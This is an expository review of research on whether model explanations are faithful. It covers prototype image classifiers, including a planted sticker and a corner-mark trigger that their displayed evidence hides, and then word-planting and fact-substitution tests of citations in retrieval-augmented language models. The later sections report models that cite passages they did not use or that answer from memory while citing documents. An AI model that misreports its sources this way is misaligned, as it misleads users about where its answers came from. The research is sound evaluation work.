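During training, the prototypes start as free vectors that need not correspond to any image. The training procedure then replaces each one with the closest vector from a training photograph of the same species. Each prototype therefore comes from one grid position in one photograph, so the model can show a picture of it.

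So far, the claim of faithfulness holds because the final step is a weighted sum, which shows exactly how much each prototype contributed to the answer.

### Where the picture departs from the score

ProtoPNet shows a piece of the training photograph next to a piece of the new photograph, because a list of numbers would mean nothing to a reader. To find each piece, it enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image and crops around the top 5% of values. This assumes that the vector at each grid position depends only on the part of the image beneath it.

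That assumption is false for commonly used networks. The receptive field of a grid position is the area of the image that can affect its vector. *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) gives it as 427 by 427 pixels for ResNet-50, a popular network, while bird classifiers usually receive images of 224 by 224 pixels. Every vector can therefore depend on the whole photograph. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) points out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

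Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, use a tiny network to prove that the crop can be entirely wrong. The input is a 3-by-3 image with only the top-left pixel lit. The first layer shifts every value one step down and to the right, so the lit value lands in the centre. The second layer makes the same shift but keeps only some of the positions, producing a 2-by-2 grid with the lit value at the bottom right. Stretching this grid back over the image highlights the bottom-right corner, although the top-left pixel alone produced the result. Real networks are less contrived, so experiments are needed to measure how far their crops are wrong.

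### Deleting the pixels in the picture

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and a related model, ProtoTree, which uses its prototypes in a decision tree. Each branching point measures how strongly one prototype is present in the image, and the results lead towards a class. Both models find their crops by stretching the grid, but ProtoTree first discards every position except the best match.

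If a crop shows what the network compared, blackening the pixels it marks as most important should lower the similarity score. Xu-Darme and colleagues blackened up to 2% of each image in small steps and recorded how much of the original similarity remained on average. They did the same with randomly chosen pixels, and with pixels chosen by Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), a method from Gautam and colleagues. PRP starts from the similarity score at the winning grid position and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, dividing it at each step according to how much each unit contributed. The results for new photographs, with ResNet-50 as the network, were as follows:

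| Model and images | Similarity left: model's own picture | Similarity left: PRP | Similarity left: random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 71% | 61% | 93% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88% | 68% | 94% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 95% | 65% | 98% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 91% | 71% | 97% |

ProtoTree's pictures were barely better than chance. ProtoPNet's did better on birds, but the researchers had cropped those photographs around the bird, so even a badly placed picture was likely to include part of it. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a longer version of the study, describes one image in which deleting the pixels shown in the model's own picture had almost no effect on the similarity, while deleting the 0.5% of pixels that PRP ranked highest cut it to about 2% of its original value.

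Blackening pixels makes an image unlike anything in the training data, so a network's output may change because the image is unusual as well as because information is missing. Xu-Darme and colleagues therefore blackened no more than 2% of the pixels. Blackening random pixels provides a further control, since it also makes the image unusual.

The misplaced pictures also gave a false impression of what ProtoTree had learned. CUB-200-2011 includes an outline of each bird, so Xu-Darme and colleagues could count the pictures with less than 5% of their area on the bird. By this measure, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in new photographs appeared to be background. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%. Someone inspecting the original pictures could have wrongly concluded that the model recognised birds by their background, and rejected it for that reason.

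### Giving every pixel its share

Wolf and colleagues propose another replacement for the crops, called ProtoPFaith. It calculates a Shapley value for each pixel, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the distance to the prototype when that pixel is added to a group of others, taken over all possible groups. The pixels' values add up to the difference in distance between the full image and a blank one. An exact calculation would take far too long for a photograph, so ProtoPFaith approximates it. The method also requires some changes to ProtoPNet, including dropping the logarithm from the similarity formula.

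Wolf and colleagues compared the two kinds of picture using the training image behind each prototype, where the distance to the prototype is zero. They removed the highest-ranked pixels first, which should make the distance grow quickly if the ranking is good. Their measure of this growth was 3.72 for ProtoPFaith and 0.0004 for ProtoPNet's own pictures on birds, 1.85 and 0.0018 on dogs, and 8.82 and 0.0014 on chest X-rays.

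These gaps are far larger than the ones Xu-Darme and colleagues found for ProtoPNet. Part of the reason may be that one study measured distance and the other measured similarity, which falls steeply as distance rises from zero. Under the formula above, raising the squared distance from 0 to 0.01 cuts the similarity from 9.2 to 4.6, so removing pixels can halve the similarity while hardly affecting the distance. The studies agree that the original crops are worse than the alternatives, but the factor of a thousand in *Keep the Faith* does not imply a thousandfold difference in faithfulness.

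ProtoPFaith's pictures are also harder to understand because they spread over most of the image. Wolf and colleagues take this spread as a sign that each prototype summarises most of an image rather than a part such as a beak or a wing. If so, the neat crop that made ProtoPNet appealing was plausible because it left out most of what the network had used. PRP and ProtoPFaith are separate explanation methods, which ProtoPNet was supposed not to need.

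### A planted sticker

The bird experiments can't establish for certain what the network relied on, so Gautam and colleagues planted a feature themselves. They added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training images, then trained ProtoPNet to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. The model learned to rely on the square and recognised almost no stop signs without it.

If the pictures were reliable, an engineer could find the prototypes that had learned the square and delete them. None of the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly showed it, but two seemed to include part of it. Deleting those two at first appeared to work:

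| Version of the model | Stop signs with the square | Stop signs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 100% | under 7% |
| Two suspect prototypes deleted | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| Final weights then retrained | 88.8% | 38.2% |

Retraining the final weights only changes how much each remaining prototype counts, so the other eight must already have carried information about the square, although their pictures didn't clearly show it. In a second model, trained with the square on half of the stop signs, the pictures again linked two prototypes to the square. Deleting them left accuracy on signs with the square at 100%. PRP showed that all ten prototypes responded to the square to some degree, and another test found that two of them also responded strongly to random noise.

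An auditor who relies on bad pictures can mistake a sound model for a biased one, as with ProtoTree, or mistake a bias for a local fault that could be removed, as here.

### Similar in what respect?

Even a correctly placed picture does not show which property of the patch mattered. Two bird heads side by side suggest that the model matched the shape or colour of the head, but it may have matched something people hardly notice.

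Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* using JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in images. They compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species out of 200 to imitate a dataset collected from two sources. They then trained three ProtoPNets, each on a different underlying network, and tested them on new photographs.

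When the test photographs had the same pattern of compression, the models were right 80% to 82% of the time. When none of them was compressed, accuracy fell to between 45% and 50%. Only the photographs of the compressed species differed between the two tests, so accuracy on those species must have dropped by more than 60 percentage points to account for the whole loss. Removing the compression also sharply lowered the similarity scores of the best-matching prototypes, and other prototypes often took their place. Yet the pictures had shown ordinary parts of birds, with no sign that compression mattered.

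Compressing a random half of the images in every species during training largely solved the accuracy problem. The new models were 75% to 78% accurate with or without compression, and their similarity scores became steadier, though not fully stable. To use this remedy, the designer must already know about the irrelevant feature, which the pictures were supposed to reveal.

Hoffmann and colleagues also found that changes to a photograph too small for people to see could move a prototype's best match to an absurd place, such as from a bird's head to its stomach, without changing the predicted species. Such changes worked on 99.5% of the photographs they tried with one network and 93% with another. Training the models to resist them reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but also cut ordinary accuracy by about 20 percentage points. They point out that such mistakes are easy to spot in pictures of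 birds but would be much harder to spot in medical images, where people may hope to learn from the model which patterns matter.

### Birds that match cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, asked how much a classifier's accuracy depends on what its prototypes depict. They used ProtoViT, a newer prototype model built on a vision transformer, the type of network that has largely replaced convolutional ones. They took models trained to recognise the 200 bird species and replaced their prototypes with pieces of photographs of cars. They also tried prototypes from bird species outside the dataset. The models' accuracy at recognising birds was as follows:

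| Underlying network | Original bird prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The best model lost only 1.5 percentage points when it explained its answers with cars. In one example, it identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because the bird's eye matched a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

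A likely explanation is that the prototypes matter more as reference points than as pictures of birds. Someone who knows their distance from enough landmarks of any kind can work out where they are. Similarly, DeiT-Small had 2,000 prototypes, and a bird's similarities to that many vectors may be enough to identify it, whatever the vectors came from.

The car pictures are faithful in a narrow sense, because the model compares each bird with vectors taken from cars and the results determine its answer. But the pictures have no connection to the answer that would help a person understand it. Knowing that the model used a piece of evidence in its calculation therefore guarantees little, since almost anything can be used there.

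The experiment also shows that a designer could choose prototypes because they look convincing, with little effect on accuracy, the usual measure of quality. Some losses were larger, though. The smallest model lost nearly 7 points, and a cruder substitution lowered accuracy by about 12.5 points on average. Cars are also easy to notice, but prototypes from other bird species would be much harder to spot, and they lowered accuracy about as little. Baniecki and Biecek expect people to find resemblances in such pictures because they are looking for them, but testing this would require experiments with readers.

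Some prototype models never replace their vectors with ones from real photographs, so this substitution does not apply to them. Baniecki and Biecek trained versions of one such model, PIP-Net, on skin lesions and bone X-rays. These versions changed their diagnosis when a small mark appeared in the corner of an image, but displayed evidence close to that of the original model. The mark changed the diagnosis in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the network and the dataset. In the successful examples they present, the evidence does not point to the mark. Inspecting the prototypes beforehand would not have helped either, because none of the images used to illustrate them contained the mark.

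### A network that sees less

Djoumessi and colleagues address the misplaced pictures by changing the network. Their Proto-BagNet limits each grid position to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so the model can show exactly the area that produced each score. They used it to detect drusen, small deposits associated with age-related macular degeneration, in retinal scans of 496 by 496 pixels. The model has five prototypes for healthy eyes and five for diseased ones, and for each prototype it averages the five best matches in the scan instead of keeping only the top one.

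To check the faithfulness of a model that detects drusen in eye scans, researchers hid everything in each test scan except the patches that best matched the model's prototypes. If the model had been using anything else, its performance should have changed. Its AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.992 with and without the hidden areas. When the researchers also hid the patches that matched the disease prototypes, the predicted probability of drusen in diseased eyes fell by 0.42 on average. In 40 scans marked by an ophthalmologist, 84% of the patches that matched a disease prototype contained drusen.

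This design was less accurate. Proto-BagNet classified 96.8% of the test scans correctly, compared with 99.8% for ProtoPNet. It detected 94.0% of the 248 diseased scans, compared with 99.6%, so it missed about 15 instead of one. Drusen also suit the design because they fit inside a small patch, but a disease that changes the overall shape of an organ might not. A 33-pixel patch shows readers where the evidence is but not which property of the patch the network matched, so a faint trace like JPEG compression could mislead them here too.

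### Neighbours that enter the prediction

Neighbour models use individual past cases in place of a fixed set of prototypes. The best-known example in language modelling is the kNN-LM, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Generalization through Memorization*. It adds a memory to an ordinary language model. For every position in a collection of text, the memory stores a vector representing the preceding words, together with the token that came next. To predict the next token of a new text, the system finds the k stored vectors closest to the current one. Each of these neighbours votes for the token that followed it, and closer neighbours have more weight. The system then blends the votes with the model's own prediction:

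p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, p_kNN is the neighbours' probability for y, p_LM is the model's own probability for y, and λ is the weight given to p_kNN.

Suppose λ is 0.25, the neighbours give a token a probability of 0.2, and the model gives it 0.6. The neighbours contribute 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and the model contributes 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, for a total of 0.5. The neighbours therefore supply a tenth of the token's final probability, but they also make the token less likely, since the model alone would have given it 0.6. If a system displayed one of the neighbours that support this token, it would be showing evidence that entered the calculation, but a reader who took that neighbour as the reason for the answer would be badly wrong.

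The neighbours can also dominate a kNN-LM's prediction. If they have a weight of 0.25 and give a token a probability of 0.9, while the language model gives it 0.1, they contribute three-quarters of its final probability of 0.3. This share is easy to calculate for every token, so a kNN-LM could report it next to the neighbours it displays. Few kinds of displayed evidence allow such an exact statement of their influence. The share doesn't explain why the network placed two passages close together, which is as unclear here as it is for ProtoPNet's vectors.

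A kNN-LM predicts text better than the same language model without the memory, even when the memory contains only text that the model was trained on. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) found three main causes. The memory uses a different internal representation of the text from the one the model normally predicts from, the search for neighbours is approximate instead of exact, and a temperature setting controls how sharply the votes favour the closest neighbours. They used these insights to improve an ordinary language model's predictions without any retrieval, so the kNN-LM's advantage does not by itself show that the neighbours supply useful precedents.

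Better predictions are poor evidence that the neighbours work as reasons. If an approximate search helps, the benefit can't depend on always finding the closest precedent. The benefit also doesn't come only from the content of particular passages if a model can gain some of it without neighbours. The neighbours still affect each prediction by the amount in the formula, but they may do so more as a statistical correction than as a set of relevant cases.

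### Neighbours fetched afterwards

If a system retrieves training examples only to explain a prediction, the model does not use them at prediction time, so they cannot be called faithful by construction. Whether they reflect the model at all depends on how the system measures similarity.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, compared 14 such measures on images, text and tables, using three tests. The randomisation test ranks all the training examples by their similarity to a new input, first with the trained model and then with an untrained one whose weights are random. If the two rankings are much the same, the measure is ignoring what the model learned. The identical-class test checks whether the top example belongs to the class the model predicted, so that a system does not justify "cat" with a picture of a dog. For the identical-subclass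 test, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained a model on those, and checked whether the top example came from the same original class as the input. Four of the measures illustrate the range of results:

| Measure of similarity | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the raw inputs | Failed | 62% | 64% |
| Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer | Passed | 89% | 64% |
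| Influence function | Passed | 37% | 31% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75% |

Distance between raw inputs always fails the first test because it does not depend on the model. Some measures that combined all of the network's layers also failed, with correlations above 0.7 on some datasets between the rankings from the trained and untrained models. A system using one of these measures could show much the same evidence for a trained model as for an untrained one.

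The gradient of an example is the direction and size of the change it would make to the model's weights in training. The best measure, cosine similarity, compares only the directions of two gradients. Several of the others, including influence functions, also depend on the gradients' size. Hanawa and colleagues found that with these measures, a few training examples with very large gradients came up repeatedly, whatever the input, so they recommend cosine similarity.

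Hanawa and colleagues' recommendation is reasonable if the aim is to find examples that users will accept. But only their randomisation test concerns faithfulness, and passing it shows just that the evidence depends on the model in some way. They designed the other two tests to measure plausibility. The identical-class test rewards a form of post-rationalisation, because a system could pass it every time by searching only the training examples that have the label the model predicted. The winning measure does something similar but milder, because it calculates the new input's gradient using the predicted label. In the simple case that Hanawa and colleagues analyse mathematically, this favours training examples with the same label.

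Influence functions did badly on both plausibility tests, yet they come closest to the contributive attribution described earlier. They estimate how much the model's error on an input would grow if a training example had been left out. A picture of a dog may have had a large effect on how a model recognises cats, by teaching it the boundary between the two, even though the picture makes a strange explanation. The low scores of influence functions therefore do not prove that they are unfaithful. They are open to abuse, though, as Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) showed in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*.

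### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures that apply to any kind of explanation and do not require access to the model's internals. They imagine a model that identifies landscapes from photographs and labels one "savannah" because it contains a zebra. Consistency asks whether other photographs that receive the explanation "contains a zebra" also receive the label "savannah". Sufficiency asks the same about every photograph that contains a zebra, including those for which the system gave another explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree". If f(x) is the prediction for input x and e(x) is its explanation, then

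consistency at x = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x))

sufficiency at x = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′)

where x′ is another input drawn at random from those the system will meet in use. Averaging over all inputs gives a score for the whole system.

Suppose a diagnostic system shows the same past case to 100 patients, and predicts that 90 of them have a benign tumour and 10 a malignant one. Consistency is about 90% for the first group and 10% for the second, so the average across all 100 patients is 82%. The past case can't be the whole reason for the predictions, because patients who were shown the same case received different predictions.

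Sufficiency is harder to define for neighbours, because it isn't obvious when a past case "applies" to a new patient. Dasgupta and colleagues offer two definitions. A case could apply to every patient for whom it is the nearest case in the archive, but a reader would need access to the archive to check this. Or it could apply to every patient within a fixed distance of it, which is easier to check.

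Consistency and sufficiency detect different faults. A system could wait for the model's answer and then show the one stock picture assigned to that class. Its consistency would be perfect, because the choice of picture reveals the answer, as in the encoding examples. Sufficiency could detect the fault, since some inputs that closely resemble the stock picture for one class would probably receive a different prediction. But high scores on both would show only that the evidence is associated with the prediction, not that the model used it.

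It may be impossible to estimate either measure for large archives. An auditor needs to see the same explanation at least twice to check whether the predictions agree, so the number of test cases has to be comparable to the number of different explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues tried this on decision trees that served as their own explanations, where the true score is 100%. For a tree with 2,048 possible explanations, they needed 4,300 test cases before the estimate reached 90%. They also proved that if every input receives a different explanation, no finite number of cases can distinguish a system that scores 100% from one that scores 50%. A system that draws its neighbours from millions of training examples will rarely give the same explanation twice, so an auditor would have to group similar neighbours, and the result would depend on the grouping.

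## Experiments that plant words in uncited sources

Researchers can calculate exactly how much each neighbour contributed to a kNN-LM's prediction. They have no such figure for the passages a language model cites, so they have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it used them. One method, the planting test, starts with an answer that has citations. The researcher copies a few words of the answer into a passage the model did not cite, asks the question again, and checks whether the model now cites that passage.

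In one example from *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Mehedi Khan and Md. Shariful Islam Bhuyan gave a model five passages and asked it who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an extract from an article about him that mentions the role. Passage 4 summarised an episode of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt and supported the answer.

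### The test on Command R+

Wallat and colleagues introduced the test to check whether a model keeps its citations when irrelevant text is added. They ran it on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, using Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. They planted the statements the model had cited sources for, which were typically about four tokens long.

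In one case, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films and cited two documents. Wallat and colleagues added his name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and included that passage in the prompt. The model repeated its answer and cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two documents.

They planted statements in three kinds of passage:

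| Passage that received the words | Tests | Statement reappeared | Model cited the passage for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for a different question | 1,344 | 936 (70%) | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 (68%) | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 (63%) | 290 (55%) |

The percentages in the last column exclude tests in which the original statement did not reappear. Wallat and colleagues discarded these because a changed answer may come from a different process, and because they could no longer compare citations of the same statement. This is reasonable, but the 57% therefore describes only the two-thirds of cases in which the answer was stable. The 273 citations are 39% of all 702 tests.

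The model was also doing more than matching words. If it had only looked for the planted words, it should have cited a passage about Nixon as often as a relevant one. The passage's subject probably mattered, but position may also explain part of the difference, because Wallat and colleagues added the passages from other questions at the end of the list, and Command R+ cited the first document more than twice as often as the fifth.

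An earlier version of the study, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), reported the same three rates. The 2025 version adds a check on whether the doctored passages contained enough information to produce the answer. Whenever the model had cited one, the researchers asked the question again with only that passage in the prompt. The model produced its original statement 14% to 21% of the time, depending on the kind of passage, compared with about 30% to 40% when given the documents it had originally cited.

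Wallat and colleagues conclude that most doctored passages did not contain the claim. The check supports this less firmly than they had hoped, because they expected a rate near zero for these passages. They suggest that the model may have answered from memory or used the planted words as a hint. For example, seeing "Carl Weathers" at the end of an irrelevant speech may well lead a model to infer that the name is relevant to the answer.

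### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

A model might have cited the doctored passage even without the planted words. Wallat and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, so Khan and Bhuyan added a no-planting control, which repeats the test without the words. They define the attributable rate as

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

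They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on about 500 questions from each of four datasets. They told it to answer only from five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They took the four consecutive words with the most letters from each cited sentence and planted them in a passage that the sentence had not cited. They then found the sentence in the new answer that shared the most words with the original sentence and checked whether it cited the altered passage.

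For passages that the search had returned but the model had not cited for the sentence, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt exactly. Khan and Bhuyan had the model always choose its most probable next token, so the same prompt produces the same answer and the same citations. The attributable rate therefore equals the raw rate:

| Dataset | Sentences tested | Citation moved to the doctored passage | Attributable rate |
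|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 371 | 52 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (questions with several answers) | 319 | 29 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (questions about Wikipedia) | 433 | 64 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (questions about web pages) | 864 | 25 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan can't say whether the low rate on RAGTruth comes from its web text, its longer answers or something else. The result on Natural Questions also calls for some caution, because for 37% of the questions all five passages came from a single document. A moved citation there still led to the right document, but to the wrong part of it.

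For passages taken from a different question, the researchers had to measure a control rate, because inserting the passage changes the prompt even without the planted words. On HAGRID, the model cited the inserted passage in 37 of 433 cases with the words and 4 of 433 without them, so the rate attributable to the words was 8.5% − 0.9% = 7.6%. Across all models and datasets, the models cited an inserted passage without planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

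The control made the most difference when the model had already cited the doctored passage for another sentence. Suppose the first sentence of an answer cites passage 1 and the second cites passage 2. The researcher copies words from the first sentence into passage 2 and counts a success if the new answer cites passage 2 anywhere. The second sentence will usually still cite it, for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan selected passages that the model already cited, so the citation rate without planted words was 100%. With planted words it was 79% to 90%, which would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalisation if there were no control. Subtracting the control rate gives an attributable rate of −10 to −21 percentage points.

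When they counted only citations attached to the sentence they had taken the words from, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%, though only RAGTruth, at 11%, had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues say they also counted only citations for the planted statement, so this error should not explain their 55%.

Adding words from the answer to a passage should, if anything, make the model more likely to cite it, yet the passage lost all its citations in 10% to 21% of cases (the negative rates). Small edits apparently disturb citations for reasons unrelated to matching words. Khan and Bhuyan did not run a stricter control that added four unrelated words to the same passage, which would separate the effect of these particular words from the effect of any edit. The 17 citations in 7,625 cases suggest that an edit alone rarely leads the model to cite an irrelevant passage,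 but it might more easily lead the model to cite a relevant one.

### Why one study found 57% and the other 14%

Both studies used Natural Questions and planted words in retrieved passages that the model had not cited, yet one found a rate of 57% and the other 14%. The studies differ in several ways:

- **Scoring.** Wallat and colleagues left out cases in which the original statement did not reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan kept every case. Without this exclusion, the 57% would be at least 39%.
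- **Citation format.** Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement, and cited three on average, so it could add the doctored passage to its existing citations. The 7B model had to give up its original citation to cite the doctored passage.
- **Choice of passage.** Command R+ had itself judged the uncited passages relevant. Khan and Bhuyan used any uncited passage that the search engine had returned.
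- **Choice of words.** Wallat and colleagues planted the exact statement that carried the citation, often the answer itself. The four longest consecutive words of a sentence may not include the answer.
- **Model.** Command R+ has about 15 times as many parameters, and Cohere trained it specifically to answer with citations.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed. The studies nearly agree on passages from other questions, at 12% for Command R+ and an attributable rate of 10.8% for the 7B model. If the larger model were just more error-prone in general, its rate should have been higher here too. The gap appears mainly with relevant passages, which fits the differences in citation format and choice of passage. A model allowed to cite several sources can easily add another page on the right subject, but would be less likely to add an unrelated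 one, such as a speech by Nixon.

Neither figure estimates how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. Abbas, Zia and Windridge point out in *Cited but Unused* that the highest rates on Command R+ come from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour. Their test, which changes a fact in the passages to see whether the model repeats the original, gave a rate of 2.4% for the same 7B model on QAMPARI, compared with 9.1% from planting. The 2.4% rests on only three cases, and the two tests measure different things. Theirs detects answers that did not come from the passages, while planting detects citations that move to a passage with little or no support for the answer. Their test would not detect a model that read its answer in passage 1 but cited passage 4.

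### Agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to find correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that write their own search queries and read the results before answering. The agents' developers trained all three from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, rewarding final answers that matched a reference answer. R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on whether the agent cited the passage it had used.

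The attributable rates for retrieved but uncited passages were as follows:

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The only statistically significant difference from the original model was R-Search's increase of 3.0 percentage points on RAGTruth. The increase was no longer significant when Khan and Bhuyan used passages from other questions or counted citations anywhere in the answer, so it is weak evidence that the training did harm.

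The evidence that the training did not help is also limited. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, which is half of the original model's rate on Natural Questions and most of its rate on QAMPARI. The 95% confidence interval for Search-R1 on Natural Questions runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2, so the agent's true rate could be about half the original model's. ReSearch's rate on QAMPARI could also have fallen by more than half. The results therefore make a large, general improvement unlikely, but they do not show that the training had no effect on citations.

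Khan and Bhuyan switched off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages, so that no agent could seem more faithful only because it had found better sources. But searching was what the developers had trained the agents to do. An agent that searches because it lacks a fact may be more likely to use, and cite, the page that supplies it. It could also search for pages that support an answer it would have given anyway, which would make post-rationalisation harder to detect. The experiment doesn't show which of these happens.

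The unfamiliar format may also have affected which answers the researchers could test. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, versus 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. If it declined the questions whose answers were hardest to cite correctly, its measured rate would be too low.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested some of these agents with searching switched on, but examined their reasoning instead of their citations. A separate language model judged whether the reasoning after each search took proper account of the results. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, Search-R1 scored 0.56 out of 1 and ReSearch 0.59. The agents evidently did not always use what they found, even when they had searched for it themselves. However, these scores measure whether the reasoning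 agrees with the results, and an agent could write reasoning that agrees with a page without relying on it.

Xu, Wu and colleagues then trained an agent with additional rewards for faithful reasoning. It scored about 14% higher for using search results than a comparable version of Search-R1, and it also answered more questions correctly. Khan and Bhuyan similarly propose penalizing a model during training whenever planted words lead it to cite a passage. But they always put the words at the end of a passage, so a model might pass this test by learning to ignore stray fragments there, without citing more faithfully.

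### What a moved citation proves

The Joker example is simpler to explain if the model chooses which passage to cite partly by its wording, and did so the first time too. Its original citation may have named the right passage, but only because that passage had the closest wording. If the citations did report which passage the model used, the model must have switched from an article that states the answer to a cartoon summary with four stray words at the end, while giving the same answer.

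Other evidence suggests that models choose citations based on superficial cues. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal workings of an 8-billion-parameter model and found that its decision to cite relied heavily on matching names between the question and the document. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding information about each document's author changed the quality of models' citations by 3% to 18%.

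One objection to this inference is that planting words changes the evidence. The doctored passage is about the Joker and ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", so it comes close to stating the answer. A model told to answer only from the passages could reasonably cite it. The model may even have copied its wording from that passage, so the first answer could really have come from passage 1 and the second from passage 4. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a citation could move because the model is obeying the prompt, and they did not check by hand how often this happened. Wallat and colleagues note that their test assumes the added material does not change how the model produces its answer.

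Similar doubts apply to any test that edits a prompt and compares the outputs. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether its explanations match its internal process. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add that removing a comma can change a language model's output. Both papers concern explanations written in words, but citations may be just as sensitive to small edits.

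The objections show that a moved citation does not prove the original citation was unfaithful. They are weaker against the broader conclusion that citations are poor evidence of what a model used. If four planted words can redirect a citation while the answer and its real support stay the same, a reader cannot rely on the citation to show where the answer came from. Citing the Nixon passage is harder to justify than citing the cartoon, because a name at the end of an unrelated speech gives almost no support to a claim about a film. The 12% rate for such passages is therefore better evidence of careless citation than the 57% rate for relevant ones, although it is much lower.

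A stable citation does not prove faithfulness either. In the Berlin example, a model could answer from memory and then cite the document with the closest wording. It would still choose document 1, which states the whole answer, after someone added "capital of Germany" to the page about night-life. The citation would count as stable in the planting test, even though the model never used document 1 to answer the question.

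## Experiments that change or remove the cited facts

The planting test leaves the original evidence in place, so changing what the documents say tests more directly whether an answer came from memory. If every retrieved passage named Bonn as Germany's capital and the model still answered "Berlin", it would have to be relying on memory.

### Replacing a fact and asking again

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge use a method they call counterfactual value substitution. They find a number, such as a year, that appears in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, then ask the question again. They conclude that the model relied on the passages if it reports the false number, and on memory if it repeats the original.

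One of their questions asks when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. After they changed the year in the passages to 1866, the model still wrote that the empire "began in 1037 when Tughril Beg founded it". It cited two passages, although neither contained 1037 any longer. In another case, they changed the first iPhone's release year to 1967, and the model took the false year from the passages and wrote that the phone came out on June 29, 1967.

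The researchers tested six models on 800 factual questions, with five passages per question. They excluded questions that mentioned the number and discarded the 19% to 24% of cases in which the new answer contained neither number.

| Model and parameters | Claims from memory | Rate (95% interval) | Cited, if from memory | Cited, if from passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 6 of 498 | 1.2% (0.6–2.6) | 17% | 12% |
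| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27 of 417 | 6.5% (4.5–9.3) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 38 of 456 | 8.3% (6.1–11.2) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 35 of 426 | 8.2% (6.0–11.2) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 56 of 420 | 13.3% (10.4–16.9) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70 of 446 | 15.7% (12.6–19.4) | 94% | 98% |

The rate rises with size among the Qwen models, but the intervals for the three largest overlap, so most of the evidence for the trend comes from the two smallest. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama's rate is nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. The last two columns show that readers can learn almost nothing from a citation about whether the model relied on memory or on the passages.

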